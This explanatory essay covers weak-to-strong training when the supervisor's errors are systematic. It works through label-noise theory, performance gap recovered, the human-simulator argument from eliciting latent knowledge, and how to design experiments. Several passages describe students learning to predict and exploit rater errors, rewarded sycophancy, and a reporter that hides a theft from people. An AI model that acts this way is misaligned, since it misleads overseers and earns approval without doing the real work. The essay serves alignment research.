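# Systematic and adversarially correlated supervisor errors in weak-to-strong training

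## What counts as a systematic supervisor error?

In weak-to-strong training, a capable AI model learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a situation they expect to face later, in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Developers commonly steer chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but they may not be able to tell whether a million lines of intricate code are safe to run.

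In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the rater with a small language model so that researchers could use existing models to measure the problem. The weaker model is the supervisor, the stronger one is the student, and the intent is the task that the supervisor should teach. Supervisors' mistakes often have a pattern. A systematic error is a wrong label that someone could have predicted from features of the input or the output.

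### The setup and its score

The basic experiment has three steps.

1. Take a small pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and train it further on true labels for the task. This model becomes the supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Train a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the student, and it never sees the true labels in training.

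For comparison, the experimenters train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues read as everything the large model knows about the task. The usual score, performance gap recovered (PGR), places the student between the supervisor and the ceiling:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

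Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of test items, the student on 86%, and the ceiling model on 95%. The student has gained 6 points out of a possible 15, so PGR is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had trained on correct labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

A student trained only on its supervisor's labels might still outperform the supervisor because of what it learned in pretraining. A large model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels need only draw out knowledge it already has. But the training objective scores the student on matching the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fitted the labels would become a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of zero.

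The central question about weak-to-strong training with flawed supervisors is therefore whether the student learns the intent or the error rule, meaning the rule that predicts where and how the supervisor's labels are wrong. If a supervisor judges whether answers are correct, its student might learn to judge correctness, but it could equally learn to predict whether the supervisor would call an answer correct. A model that does the latter is known as a human simulator when the supervisor is a person. The human simulator fits the training labels better because it matches the wrong ones too.

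A student may also inherit only part of its supervisor's error. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a study of how to choose among weak supervisors, the student inherits the parts it can represent and may filter out the rest. The student in the example above still fails on 14% of items, and its PGR of 0.4 does not show whether those failures came from its supervisor or were its own.

### Four kinds of error in one task

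In the running example, each item is a question with a proposed answer, which the supervisor labels "correct" or "incorrect". The supervisor labels 1,000 items and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 20%. Very different supervisors could produce those 200 wrong labels.

| Kind of error | What the supervisor does | Nearest class in label-noise theory |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Gives the wrong verdict on one item in five, whatever the item | Uniform |
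| Errors that depend on difficulty | Judges simple sums well and long proofs badly | Instance-dependent |
| A coherent wrong rule | Gives the wrong verdict whenever the answer is long | Agnostic |
| Errors that favour agreement | Accepts a wrong answer if it matches the supervisor's own opinion | Agnostic for a fixed set of answers; nearer to malicious once the student writes them |

Random flips are the only errors in the table that are not systematic. For the others, a person who had studied the supervisor could look at a new item and tell how likely its label is to be wrong. On a hard proof, the supervisor may be close to guessing, so an observer knows that the label is unreliable but not whether it is false. On a long answer, under the rule in the table, the label is always false. Difficulty also depends on the judge, as Burns and colleagues point out about chess puzzles, whose difficulty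 ratings come from human players and may not match what is difficult for a model.

A supervisor's errors can depend on answer length in two easily confused ways. The supervisor might reverse the true verdict on every long answer, so that all long answers get false labels, whether or not they are correct. Or it might label every long answer correct, so that only the incorrect long answers get false labels. The first rule is convenient for an experimenter to construct, but the second looks more like a bias that a person would have.

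A student does not necessarily learn its supervisor's systematic errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that training corrects the supervisor's errors where the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to the feedback, and that the student keeps the errors where a simple but unwanted habit, such as agreeing with the user, also fits much of the feedback.

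Computer scientists began classifying faulty labels decades before language models, and their classes help define the four kinds of error. In the uniform class, every label has the same probability η of being flipped, and η must be below one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces this class to work from 1988. The instance-dependent class, also known as Massart noise, lets the probability vary from item to item but keeps it below a fixed bound under one half, so even the hardest item is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. Difficulty errors fit this class only if the supervisor is right more than half the time on its worst items. That is not a safe assumption for a trained model because, as Diochnos observes, labels from a previously trained classifier can be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the domain.

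The length rule breaks the Massart condition because its error probability on long answers is 1. It belongs to the agnostic class, which *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) defines as labels from some function that differs from the true one on at most a share η of the items, with no limit on where the differences fall. This class is broad enough to include any supervisor that always gives the same label to the same item, since its labels are a fixed function of the input. It therefore does not distinguish a length rule from 200 scattered mistakes. Guarantees for agnostic noise cover the worst case and do not predict which errors a particular pretrained student will learn.

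Malicious noise goes further by letting an adversary replace whole examples, both item and label. Each example is open to replacement at random, with probability η. Diochnos uses the term poisoning when the adversary chooses which examples to replace, within a set budget.

The two literatures' terms are easy to confuse. In the taxonomy that Diochnos adopts, labels are "noisy at random" when the probability of a flip depends on the item and no adversary chooses which labels to flip. In the terms of the running example, these errors are systematic, because we can partly predict which items they affect.

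### Two senses of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" covers two different worries about supervisor errors, and a supervisor with no ill will can give rise to both.

One worry is that a fixed number of wrong labels will fall where they mislead the student most. Burns and colleagues built label sets of this sort, all with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. For one set, they flipped the labels on exactly those items that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence. They placed the errors deliberately to find out how bad the results could get, but a supervisor's blind spot may lie where the damage is greatest without anyone intending it. The adversary in the theory is therefore a device for working out the worst case.

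The other worry is that the supervisor's errors reward something the student can produce. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares this to a student who takes tests set by a less intelligent teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks even when the student knows they are flawed. Let R be the reward that fallible raters give and R* the reward that correct judgement would give. A model that understands human error well enough to predict R − R* can seek out outputs for which R is too high.

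Harris and colleagues built a small version of this that is close to the running task. A model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and must say whether the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and s for approving it, where s is the evaluator's suggestibility and ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If the answer is right, the model earns at least 1 for approving it and nothing for rejecting it. So whenever s is above 1, the model does best by approving every answer. The evaluator overvalues agreement but has no wish to corrupt anyone.

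The two worries differ in whether the error rate can change. Misplaced labels sit in a fixed dataset, so a supervisor that is wrong on 20% of the items stays wrong on 20% of them. When the supervisor rates outputs that the student writes, the student's behaviour determines which cases the supervisor sees, and the error rate can rise. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, raises this problem for debate, a proposed form of oversight in which AI systems argue before a human judge. It distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from the questions that trained debaters steer towards. A judge who errs on only a small share of the normal questions may err on most of the others. Suppose, in the running task, that the supervisor wrongly accepts 2% of the answers in an ordinary collection, and that all of these wrongly accepted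 answers echo its own opinions. A student that learns to write such answers could make them most of what the supervisor sees.

Label-noise theory poorly captures errors that reward outputs the student can learn to produce, because in most of its models the items come from a source the learner cannot influence. Agreement errors therefore match the malicious class only approximately. The concern about reward also does not arise in the basic three-step experiment, where the student labels items that somebody else wrote. The student can still learn an error rule that favours agreement there, but it cannot create more items that trigger the error. The term "adversarially correlated errors" covers both systematic errors that fall where they most mislead the student and systematic errors that reward outputs the student can learn to produce.

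### Why human errors have patterns

If human raters erred at random, their errors would mostly be a minor nuisance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) argues that they instead make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A student that becomes very good at fitting human feedback would then also become good at fitting human error, because the best predictor of the ratings is one that predicts the mistakes too.

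That is an argument rather than a measurement, but people who study raters describe the same thing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) write that raters introduce systematic patterns that distort scores predictably, and that even consistent raters can be inaccurate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when the evaluators check the work of models more capable than themselves.

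Whole professions can share a mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without supporting evidence until experiments corrected them. The paper argues that AI safety research contains many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On these tasks, it says, waiting for a mistake to show up in practice may be too dangerous. It adds that training on human approval makes the problem worse, because the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

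Hiring more raters doesn't correct shared errors either. Suppose three raters are each wrong on 20% of items, independently of one another. Their majority verdict is wrong on only about 10% of items. If all three instead misjudge the same long answers, and these make up 20% of items, the majority is wrong on 20%, the same as a single rater.

An experiment with random label flips is a lenient test of a student. The student cannot learn to predict which new items will have flipped labels, and with enough data the true rule remains the best fit to the labels. Success shows that the student can average out random errors, but not what it would do with errors it could learn. Burns and colleagues call error structures like random flips "very disanalogous" to the setting they care about, in which people supervise models that surpass them.

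Labels from a real small model are a better test, since the errors come from an actual lack of ability, but they may still make the problem look easier than it is. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that much of the research on weak-to-strong training assumes clean data, whereas in practice both the supervisor and the examples it labels often carry systematic biases. Burns and colleagues list a subtler difference among the limits of their own setup. Large models have had little reason to learn the quirks of small ones, but they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when that person is wrong.

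## Why does the pattern of errors matter when the error rate is fixed?

With unlimited labels and enough capacity, a student trained to match its supervisor would learn the rule that agrees with the supervisor most often on new items. That rule depends on how the wrong labels are distributed across items, not just on how many there are. When 20% of the labels are wrong, the rule may be right on every item or on little more than 60% of them.

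### The same 20% in four places

The supervisor in the earlier example judges whether answers are correct and gets 20% of them wrong. We assume the student can work out the true verdict and see each answer's length, and that nothing else helps it predict the labels.

| Where the wrong labels fall | Best predictor of the labels | Labels it matches | Items it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | The true verdict | 80% | 100% |
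| On all of the longest 20% of answers | The true verdict, reversed on long answers | 100% | 80% |
| On 80% of the longest 25% | The true verdict, reversed on long answers | 95% | 75% |
| On 40% of the longest 50% | The true verdict | 80% | 100% |

When the supervisor's errors are random flips, the student's best prediction of each label is the true verdict. If the supervisor instead always misjudges the longest fifth of the answers, the student can match every label by reversing the true verdict on those answers. A student that does this copies its supervisor exactly, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.

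The student does worst when the supervisor mislabels 80% of the longest quarter of answers. The student cannot distinguish these from the long answers that are labeled correctly, so it matches the most labels by giving the wrong verdict on every long answer. It is then wrong on 25% of all items, while the supervisor is wrong on 20%. With a strong ceiling of 100%, PGR is −0.25.

When 40% of the labels on the longer half of the answers are wrong, the errors still depend on length, but reversing the true verdict on long answers no longer helps a model match the labels, because the true verdict matches 60% of them and its reverse matches only 40%.

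### The one-half condition

For yes-or-no labels, the general rule comes from comparing two predictions. Take a group of items that look alike to the student apart from their true verdict, and let η be the share of them that the supervisor mislabels, whichever verdict is true. Predicting the truth matches a share 1 − η of the labels. Predicting the opposite matches a share η. The truth is the better prediction exactly when

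η < 1/2

So the best predictor gets every example in a group right if fewer than half of the group's labels are wrong, and every example wrong if more than half are.

The best predictor's error rate is also limited to less than twice the supervisor's. The supervisor's error rate is the average of η over all items, while the best predictor's is the share of items in groups where η is above one half. The supervisor mislabels more than half the items in each of those groups, so its error rate is more than half their combined share. With 20% wrong labels, the best predictor must therefore be wrong on less than 40% of items. If long answers make up 39% of the items and the supervisor misjudges a little over 51% of them and no other items, its error rate is 20% and the best predictor is right only 61% of the time.

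With more than two possible labels, the correct label only has to be the most common one in its group. If the errors on a four-option question are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the correct label remains the most common until 75% of the labels are wrong.

The effect of a supervisor's errors depends heavily on which items the student can tell apart. A trained model that always gives its top answer labels the same item the same way every time, so its chance of error on any single item is either 0 or 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) objects for this reason to treating a weak model's labels as noisy. An error rate such as 40% arises only because the student groups together items that the supervisor treats differently. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 40% of long answers, and these are the ones that contain an equation.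 A student that can detect equations can separate the correctly labeled long answers from the mislabeled ones, and the predictor that best fits the supervisor's labels then copies every mistake. A student that can distinguish more features may understand the task better, but it can also detect more of the supervisor's error rule.

A supervisor that accepts every long answer leads to the same result. If 40% of answers are long and half of those are incorrect, it is wrong on 20% of all items. Half of its labels on long answers are wrong, but a student that can tell correct answers from incorrect ones can fit the two groups separately. Every label on the long, incorrect answers is wrong, so the student matches the most labels by accepting those answers too.

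### Why a trained student may stop short of the best predictor

Real students train on a limited number of labels, and they start out with a bias towards some rules over others. A Bayesian calculation gives an idea of how long this can protect the intent. Suppose a learner gives every candidate rule a prior probability that halves with each extra bit needed to describe the rule. It compares two explanations of the labels:

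- the true verdict, with random slips on 20% of items
- the true verdict, reversed on the longest 20% of answers

If the supervisor follows the length rule, each label adds an average of 0.72 bits of evidence for that rule. After 20 labels the total is about 14 bits, which a strong prior preference for the intent could outweigh. After 1,000 labels it is about 720 bits. A learner that already tracks length needs far fewer bits than that to describe "reverse the verdict on the longest fifth", so it adopts the length rule.

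Now suppose the 200 mistakes have no pattern. A rule that reproduces them would have to list which 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. That list takes about 720 bits, so the learner gains nothing by including it. Both supervisors make 200 mistakes, but the learner gains from learning them only if they have a short description.

Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, and they can memorise individual wrong labels without learning any rule behind them. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analysed a deliberately crude learner that picks a network at random from all those that fit the training labels. If a small network can express the true labelling rule, enough of the large networks that fit the labels also express it, at least approximately, for a random pick to usually do well on new items. This holds even if an adversary has altered some of the labels, but the bound on the error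 grows with the network's width multiplied by the share of altered labels. If 20% of the labels are altered, the bound exceeds 100% once the network is more than five units wide, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee therefore covers patterned mistakes only when they are very rare.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete, also keep a student from fitting its labels too closely. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simple regression model that a student's regularisation can make up for a supervisor that used too little of it. They also showed for a nonlinear model that a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for hard features that the supervisor cannot capture.

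This kind of restraint can also make correct labels worse than incorrect ones. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the right answer is 1 and the student's training halves whatever value it receives. The student therefore learns 0.5 from a correct label. It learns the right answer when the supervisor's label is 2, because the supervisor's error happens to cancel the student's own.

A student can improve on its supervisor even when it has the capacity to copy it perfectly. Wu and Sahai (2025) constructed an example in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. Their supervisor and student are both linear classifiers, and the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards 50%. The student fits all the supervisor's labels, but its accuracy on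 new items still approaches 100% if there are enough labels. With too few, it does no better than guessing.

The student succeeds because its features emphasise the direction that determines the true label more strongly than the supervisor's features do, which lets it pick out a faint signal from many labels. However, the student in this model always has more features than training examples, so the result is compatible with the claim that a student with unlimited data would copy the supervisor.

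### Errors the student cannot represent

Some errors do not pass to the student because no setting of its trainable weights would reproduce them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a formula for tasks where the output is a number and the error is the average squared difference. They call the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels the misfit, and they proved that

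student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two differ. The proof treats each possible function as a point, and the student can reach only the points in a certain region. Training takes it to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. If the truth also lies in the region, the lines from the student's point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

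The result needs four conditions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The region is convex, so that a blend of any two functions in it is also in it. This holds when training adjusts only the network's last linear layer.
- The student can represent the truth exactly.
- Training finds the true closest point, as if from unlimited data.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version that relaxes the last two conditions but adds error terms, which shrink as the student comes closer to representing the truth and as the number of labels grows.

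In experiments on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit, but the extra terms still matter in practice. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90 for the best of eight supervisors, while the student's actual error was 1.07. Ranking the supervisors by error minus misfit correctly identified the one with the best student but misordered some of the others.

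Disagreement with the supervisor does not by itself show that the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with the better internal representation supervised the one with the worse, the disagreement between them (the misfit) measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened when they gave both models very little pretraining data. The larger model then learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and their disagreements were mostly the larger model's mistakes.

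When the supervisor's errors are systematic, the student may be able to represent the supervisor's whole output, including the error rule, and so match every label. The misfit is then zero, and by the formula so is the gain. A language model can easily represent a length rule. The theorem does not cover classification, so it does not apply directly to "correct" and "incorrect" labels, but the best predictor in the running example behaves the same way.

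*Accuracy Is Not Value* makes the dependence on the student exact for a special case. Let f be the truth and e the supervisor's error, so that the supervisor's output is f + e. The student can represent only some directions in the space of functions, and training projects the supervisor's output onto those directions. Write Pe for the part of the error that the student can represent and Qe for the part that it cannot. Let A be the student's error when it trains on correct labels, which comes from the part of the truth that it cannot represent. Then, with ‖·‖² for the mean square,

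supervisor's risk = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖²

gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

"Risk" here means average squared error. The student keeps all of Pe and none of Qe, but its own limitations add A to its risk. When A is zero, the gain equals the misfit.

The paper's two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. The student can represent one of the two directions, and A is 2. In both of the following cases, the supervisors' average error is 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in the other.

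| Where the larger part of the error lies | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the direction the student cannot represent | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| In the direction the student can represent | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | −1 |

For the same supervisor risk of 5, the student's risk can be anywhere from 2, if all of the supervisor's error lies outside the student's reach, to 7, if all of it lies within reach. So knowing how accurate the supervisor is and how well the student would do on correct labels is not enough to tell whether training on the supervisor's labels will help.

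Unlabelled data cannot always show whether training on a supervisor will help, either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' outputs and the resulting students are all identical, and only the unseen true labels differ. Training on one of the supervisors reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires some correct labels, and much of the paper is about how few are enough.

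A more capable student has a smaller A and a larger Pe. A student that can represent everything has A = 0 and Qe = 0, so it reproduces its supervisor's risk of 5. The limited student in the favourable case has a lower risk, 3, because its limits happen to keep it from reproducing supervisor errors.

A supervisor's accuracy also predicts its usefulness less well when its errors are structured. In a simulation of many artificial supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. The paper does not establish whether real supervisors behave this way. Its results assume squared error and a single linear learner, such as a last layer trained on fixed features, and all of its experiments use synthetic data. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, so what the student can represent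 is not fixed in advance.

### Errors that clash with correct labels nearby

A student may be able to represent an error and still not learn it, if copying the error would force it to get other labels wrong. This is the central idea of Lang and colleagues' theory, which does cover classification. In the theory, a student is robust if it gives the same label to neighbouring texts, which might be paraphrases of each other. If a mislabelled text has correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student that copies the mistake will also get the neighbours wrong.

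How well this works depends on a property called expansion, whose strength is c. Suppose the student gives the true label to a share p of the correctly labelled items in a class, and is robust on them. Expansion means that the neighbours of those items include at least a share c × p of the mislabelled items in the same class.

If 20% of the labels in a class are wrong, with p = 90% and c = 0.8, the neighbours include at least 72% of the mislabelled items, and a robust student gets all of these right. The student gets at most 10% of the correctly labelled items and 28% of the mislabelled ones wrong, so its error rate on the class is at most 13.6%, compared with the supervisor's 20%.

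The theorem itself does not assume that anyone knows p, since measuring it would take true labels. It works from the student's disagreement with the supervisor, which anyone can measure. For a student that is robust everywhere, and under further conditions on how closely it fits the labels,

student's true error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the supervisor's error rate in the class, which must be below one half. Without expansion, the best available bound is the disagreement plus α.

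Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labels a review positive if the word "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words. But the student in the experiment was a linear classifier on a pretrained model's sentence representations, where the two words are harder to isolate.

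| True class | Supervisor's error | Measured expansion | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, with calculated bounds of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. However, the result comes from one dataset and one rule, and the researchers had only a rough method of searching for the weakest expansion, so the true expansion values may be lower.

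Whether the argument applies to the length rule depends on which answers the student treats alike. Suppose a long answer has the wrong label, and a shorter version that makes the same points has the right one. A student that treats the two versions alike will fail to match one of the labels. Since only a fifth of the answers are long, it matches more labels overall by following those on the short answers. But if an answer's neighbours are mostly about as long as it is, mislabelled answers have mislabelled neighbours, and the student can copy the rule without matching fewer labels. The same is true if the student readily treats long and short versions differently.

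Although every long answer breaks the one-half condition, the student can still correct the supervisor's errors, but only if it treats long and short answers as one group. In that group, 20% of the labels are wrong. Whether the student groups them this way depends on its pretraining and on how it is trained, not on the supervisor's error rate.

### Could a stronger student simply learn its supervisor?

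So far, a student's strength has both helped and hurt it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that strength will eventually hurt. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Its example is an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a security camera will show. The developers train another part, the reporter, on answers from people who have watched the video, so that it can answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

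This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers as long as people judge correctly. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

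Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, as in the second row of the 20% example. Christiano and colleagues argue that even correct answers would not rule it out, because the two reporters would then fit the training data equally well. Which one training produces would depend on which is easier to learn.

The balance between simulating a person and translating the AI's concepts into human ones may shift toward simulation as models get stronger. Simulation requires a model of how the person sees the world, and the size of that model does not depend on how sophisticated the AI is. Translation can become harder as the AI's concepts move further from human ones. If the AI represents a room in low-level physical detail, even working out how many people are present could require a very complicated translation. At some point, simulation becomes simpler. A strong predictor will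 also need a good model of human behaviour to make its predictions, and the reporter may be able to reuse it.

There is good reason to think the intent is simpler to learn, at least for now. Burns and colleagues observe that pretraining may already have taught the student the task but given it little reason to learn a small model's quirks. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it initially plausible that direct translation is the natural way to answer the questions.

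A larger model also doesn't necessarily contain a copy of a smaller one. Suppose a weak model is undecided between the hypotheses that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If we sample its predictions one flip at a time, we get a random mixture of heads and tails. A stronger model might include both hypotheses and still have none that describes this mixture. To imitate the weak model, it needs a hypothesis about the weak model's uncertainty. So a student may have to be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it well.

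That protects moderately stronger students but gives no lasting guarantee. As the gap widens, a student is more likely to have a suitable hypothesis, and every further label is evidence for it. One response is to cap the total weight of the supervisor's labels, so that each extra label adds less. In the calculation above, a cap of 14 bits would preserve a strong prior preference for the intent however many labels the supervisor produced. But the cap would also limit what the student could learn from correct labels, and somebody would have to choose its value.

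Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make training prefer the direct translator, and looked for a case in which each would fail.

- **Penalise computation.** The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a translator could look up the answer while a simulator has to reason through the scene as a person would. But if the human reasoning in the training questions is easy enough, and the predictor is large enough, looking up the answer could take longer.
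- **Check for consistency.** Two scenes may be almost identical, except that a person can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating a person. But a bad reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent.
- **Reward varied answers.** The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A human simulator could meet this demand by choosing at random among the situations that a person would consider possible.

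These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not that it usually will, because the researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case and rejected any with a conceivable failure. They describe their argument against consistency checks as far from watertight and say a well-chosen dataset might give direct translation a large enough speed advantage.

It is just as uncertain how far the reassuring side of the argument extends. Burns and colleagues point out that their students learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level performance on tasks like those in the experiments. That may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to draw out.

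## How can an experiment tell a learned error rule from a learned intent?

Researchers can test which rule a student learns by choosing the supervisor's errors themselves. They take a task with known answers and plant mistakes in the training labels according to a rule. Then they check how the student answers new items for which that rule gives a wrong label.

### The procedure

For the answer-checking task and the length rule, the experiment has six steps.

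1. Choose a task with known true answers that the student is able to do.
2. Choose an error rule that a program can apply to any item, such as "the answer is among the longest 20%".
3. Corrupt the training labels according to the rule, but keep true labels for the test items.
4. Prepare a control set with the same number of wrong labels, placed at random.
5. Train one copy of the student on each set, with the same settings.
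6. Test both copies on new items, and score long and short answers separately.

The task should be one where bad labels can visibly reduce performance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn arithmetic from a faulty automatic checker. The researchers set the difficulty so that the models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a faultless checker.

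The random control separates the effect of the error pattern from the effect of having any wrong labels. Some experiments use only a control with correct feedback. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), for example, compares a model trained on the true reward with one trained on a flawed reward, which gives credit to programs that pass some but not all of their tests. That comparison measures the total effect of the flawed reward. But a student trained on labels that are one-fifth wrong might do worse than the ceiling model even if it learned no error rule.

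A fair control should match not only the rate of the errors but also their direction and the unit each flip applies to, whether a single response or a whole group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of models trained with imperfect automatic checkers. In one study, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups of responses kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another, wrongly accepted programs did more harm than wrongly rejected ones at the same overall noise level.

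The experiment also needs the control because random flips may not be harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, compared with 76% when none did. A different model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards.

### Inverting the truth and replacing it

Experimenters have two common ways to build a systematic error, and the same result can mean different things depending on which one they use.

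One way to construct a systematic error is to invert the true label in some region. The length rule does this, as does one of OpenAI's constructed label sets, which flips the labels of the longest prompts. To copy the supervisor on a long answer, the student has to work out the true verdict and then reverse it, so a student that can't judge long answers can't copy the mistakes either.

The other is to replace the true concept with a different one that usually agrees with it. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, and a confident tone matches correctness on 800 of the 1,000. A supervisor that accepts every confident answer and rejects the rest is wrong on 200 items, the same number as under the length rule. But a student can copy this supervisor by judging tone alone, without assessing whether any answer is correct.

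| | Inverting the truth on long answers | Replacing the truth with confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| What the student needs in order to copy the labels | The true verdict and the answer's length | The tone |
| What a student that cannot judge answers will do | Guess on long answers | Match every label |
| Which test items are decisive | Long answers | Answers where tone and truth disagree |

So not knowing the truth could explain why a student fails to copy an inverted rule, or why it succeeds in copying a replacement. For a replacement, the test should also include both kinds of disagreement, confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones. Otherwise a student that rejects everything could pass by doing well on the confident wrong answers.

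A model can learn a different rule in place of the intended one even when every label is correct. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They kept only correctly labeled training reviews in which a mention of ambiance went with a score of 3 or 4 and no mention went with 0, 1 or 2, so the model could use mentions of ambiance to narrow down the score. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite association, where relying on ambiance lowers accuracy. In another experiment, users proposed solutions to arithmetic problems and were always right in training, so the model learned to agree with them. The researchers then tested whether it would also agree with wrong solutions.

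As in the diamond example, when two concepts fit the labels equally well, the student's choice depends on which one comes more easily to it. That ease can be measured beforehand. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair at random, such as extra punctuation or a note that some character agreed with the solution. Because the feature was unrelated to correctness, any preference for it came from the model or from the method used to elicit its answers. Most of the methods they tested followed the most salient feature even when the prompt asked for a different one.

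### Two students with the same PGR

Suppose the length rule covers 20% of items and the supervisor is right on all the others. Its accuracy is 80%, and the strong ceiling is again 95%. Two students trained on its labels could have the same total accuracy and therefore the same PGR.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on long answers | 40% | 86% |
| Accuracy on short answers | 97.5% | 86% |
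| Overall accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| PGR | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error agreement | 60% | 14% |
| Overall agreement with the supervisor | 90% | 71.6% |

Student A's overall accuracy is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 86%. It does very well on short answers and usually repeats the supervisor's mistakes on long ones. Student B makes mistakes at the same rate on short and long answers.

Error agreement tells the two apart. It is the share of items the supervisor gets wrong on which the student gives the same wrong answer:

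error agreement = items where both give the same wrong answer ÷ items the supervisor gets wrong

In a test of 1,000 items, the supervisor is wrong on the 200 long ones. Student A gives the same wrong verdict on 120 of them (60%), and Student B on 28 (14%). We should compare these rates with each student's error rate on the 800 items the supervisor gets right. Student A's error rate there is only 2.5%, so its mistakes are heavily concentrated on the items the supervisor gets wrong. Student B's is also 14%, so there is no sign that it learned the supervisor's error rule.

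Student A's error agreement of 60% still needs a check, because with yes-or-no labels a student that guessed on long answers would have an error agreement of 50%. If the ceiling model also scores about 50% on long answers, they may just be too hard for Student A. If the ceiling model and the student trained on random flips both score about 95% on them, the length rule is a much better explanation.

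For yes-or-no labels, error agreement can be worked out from three overall figures. Let g be the student's agreement with the supervisor, a the student's accuracy and e the supervisor's error rate. Then

error agreement = 1/2 + (g − a) ÷ 2e

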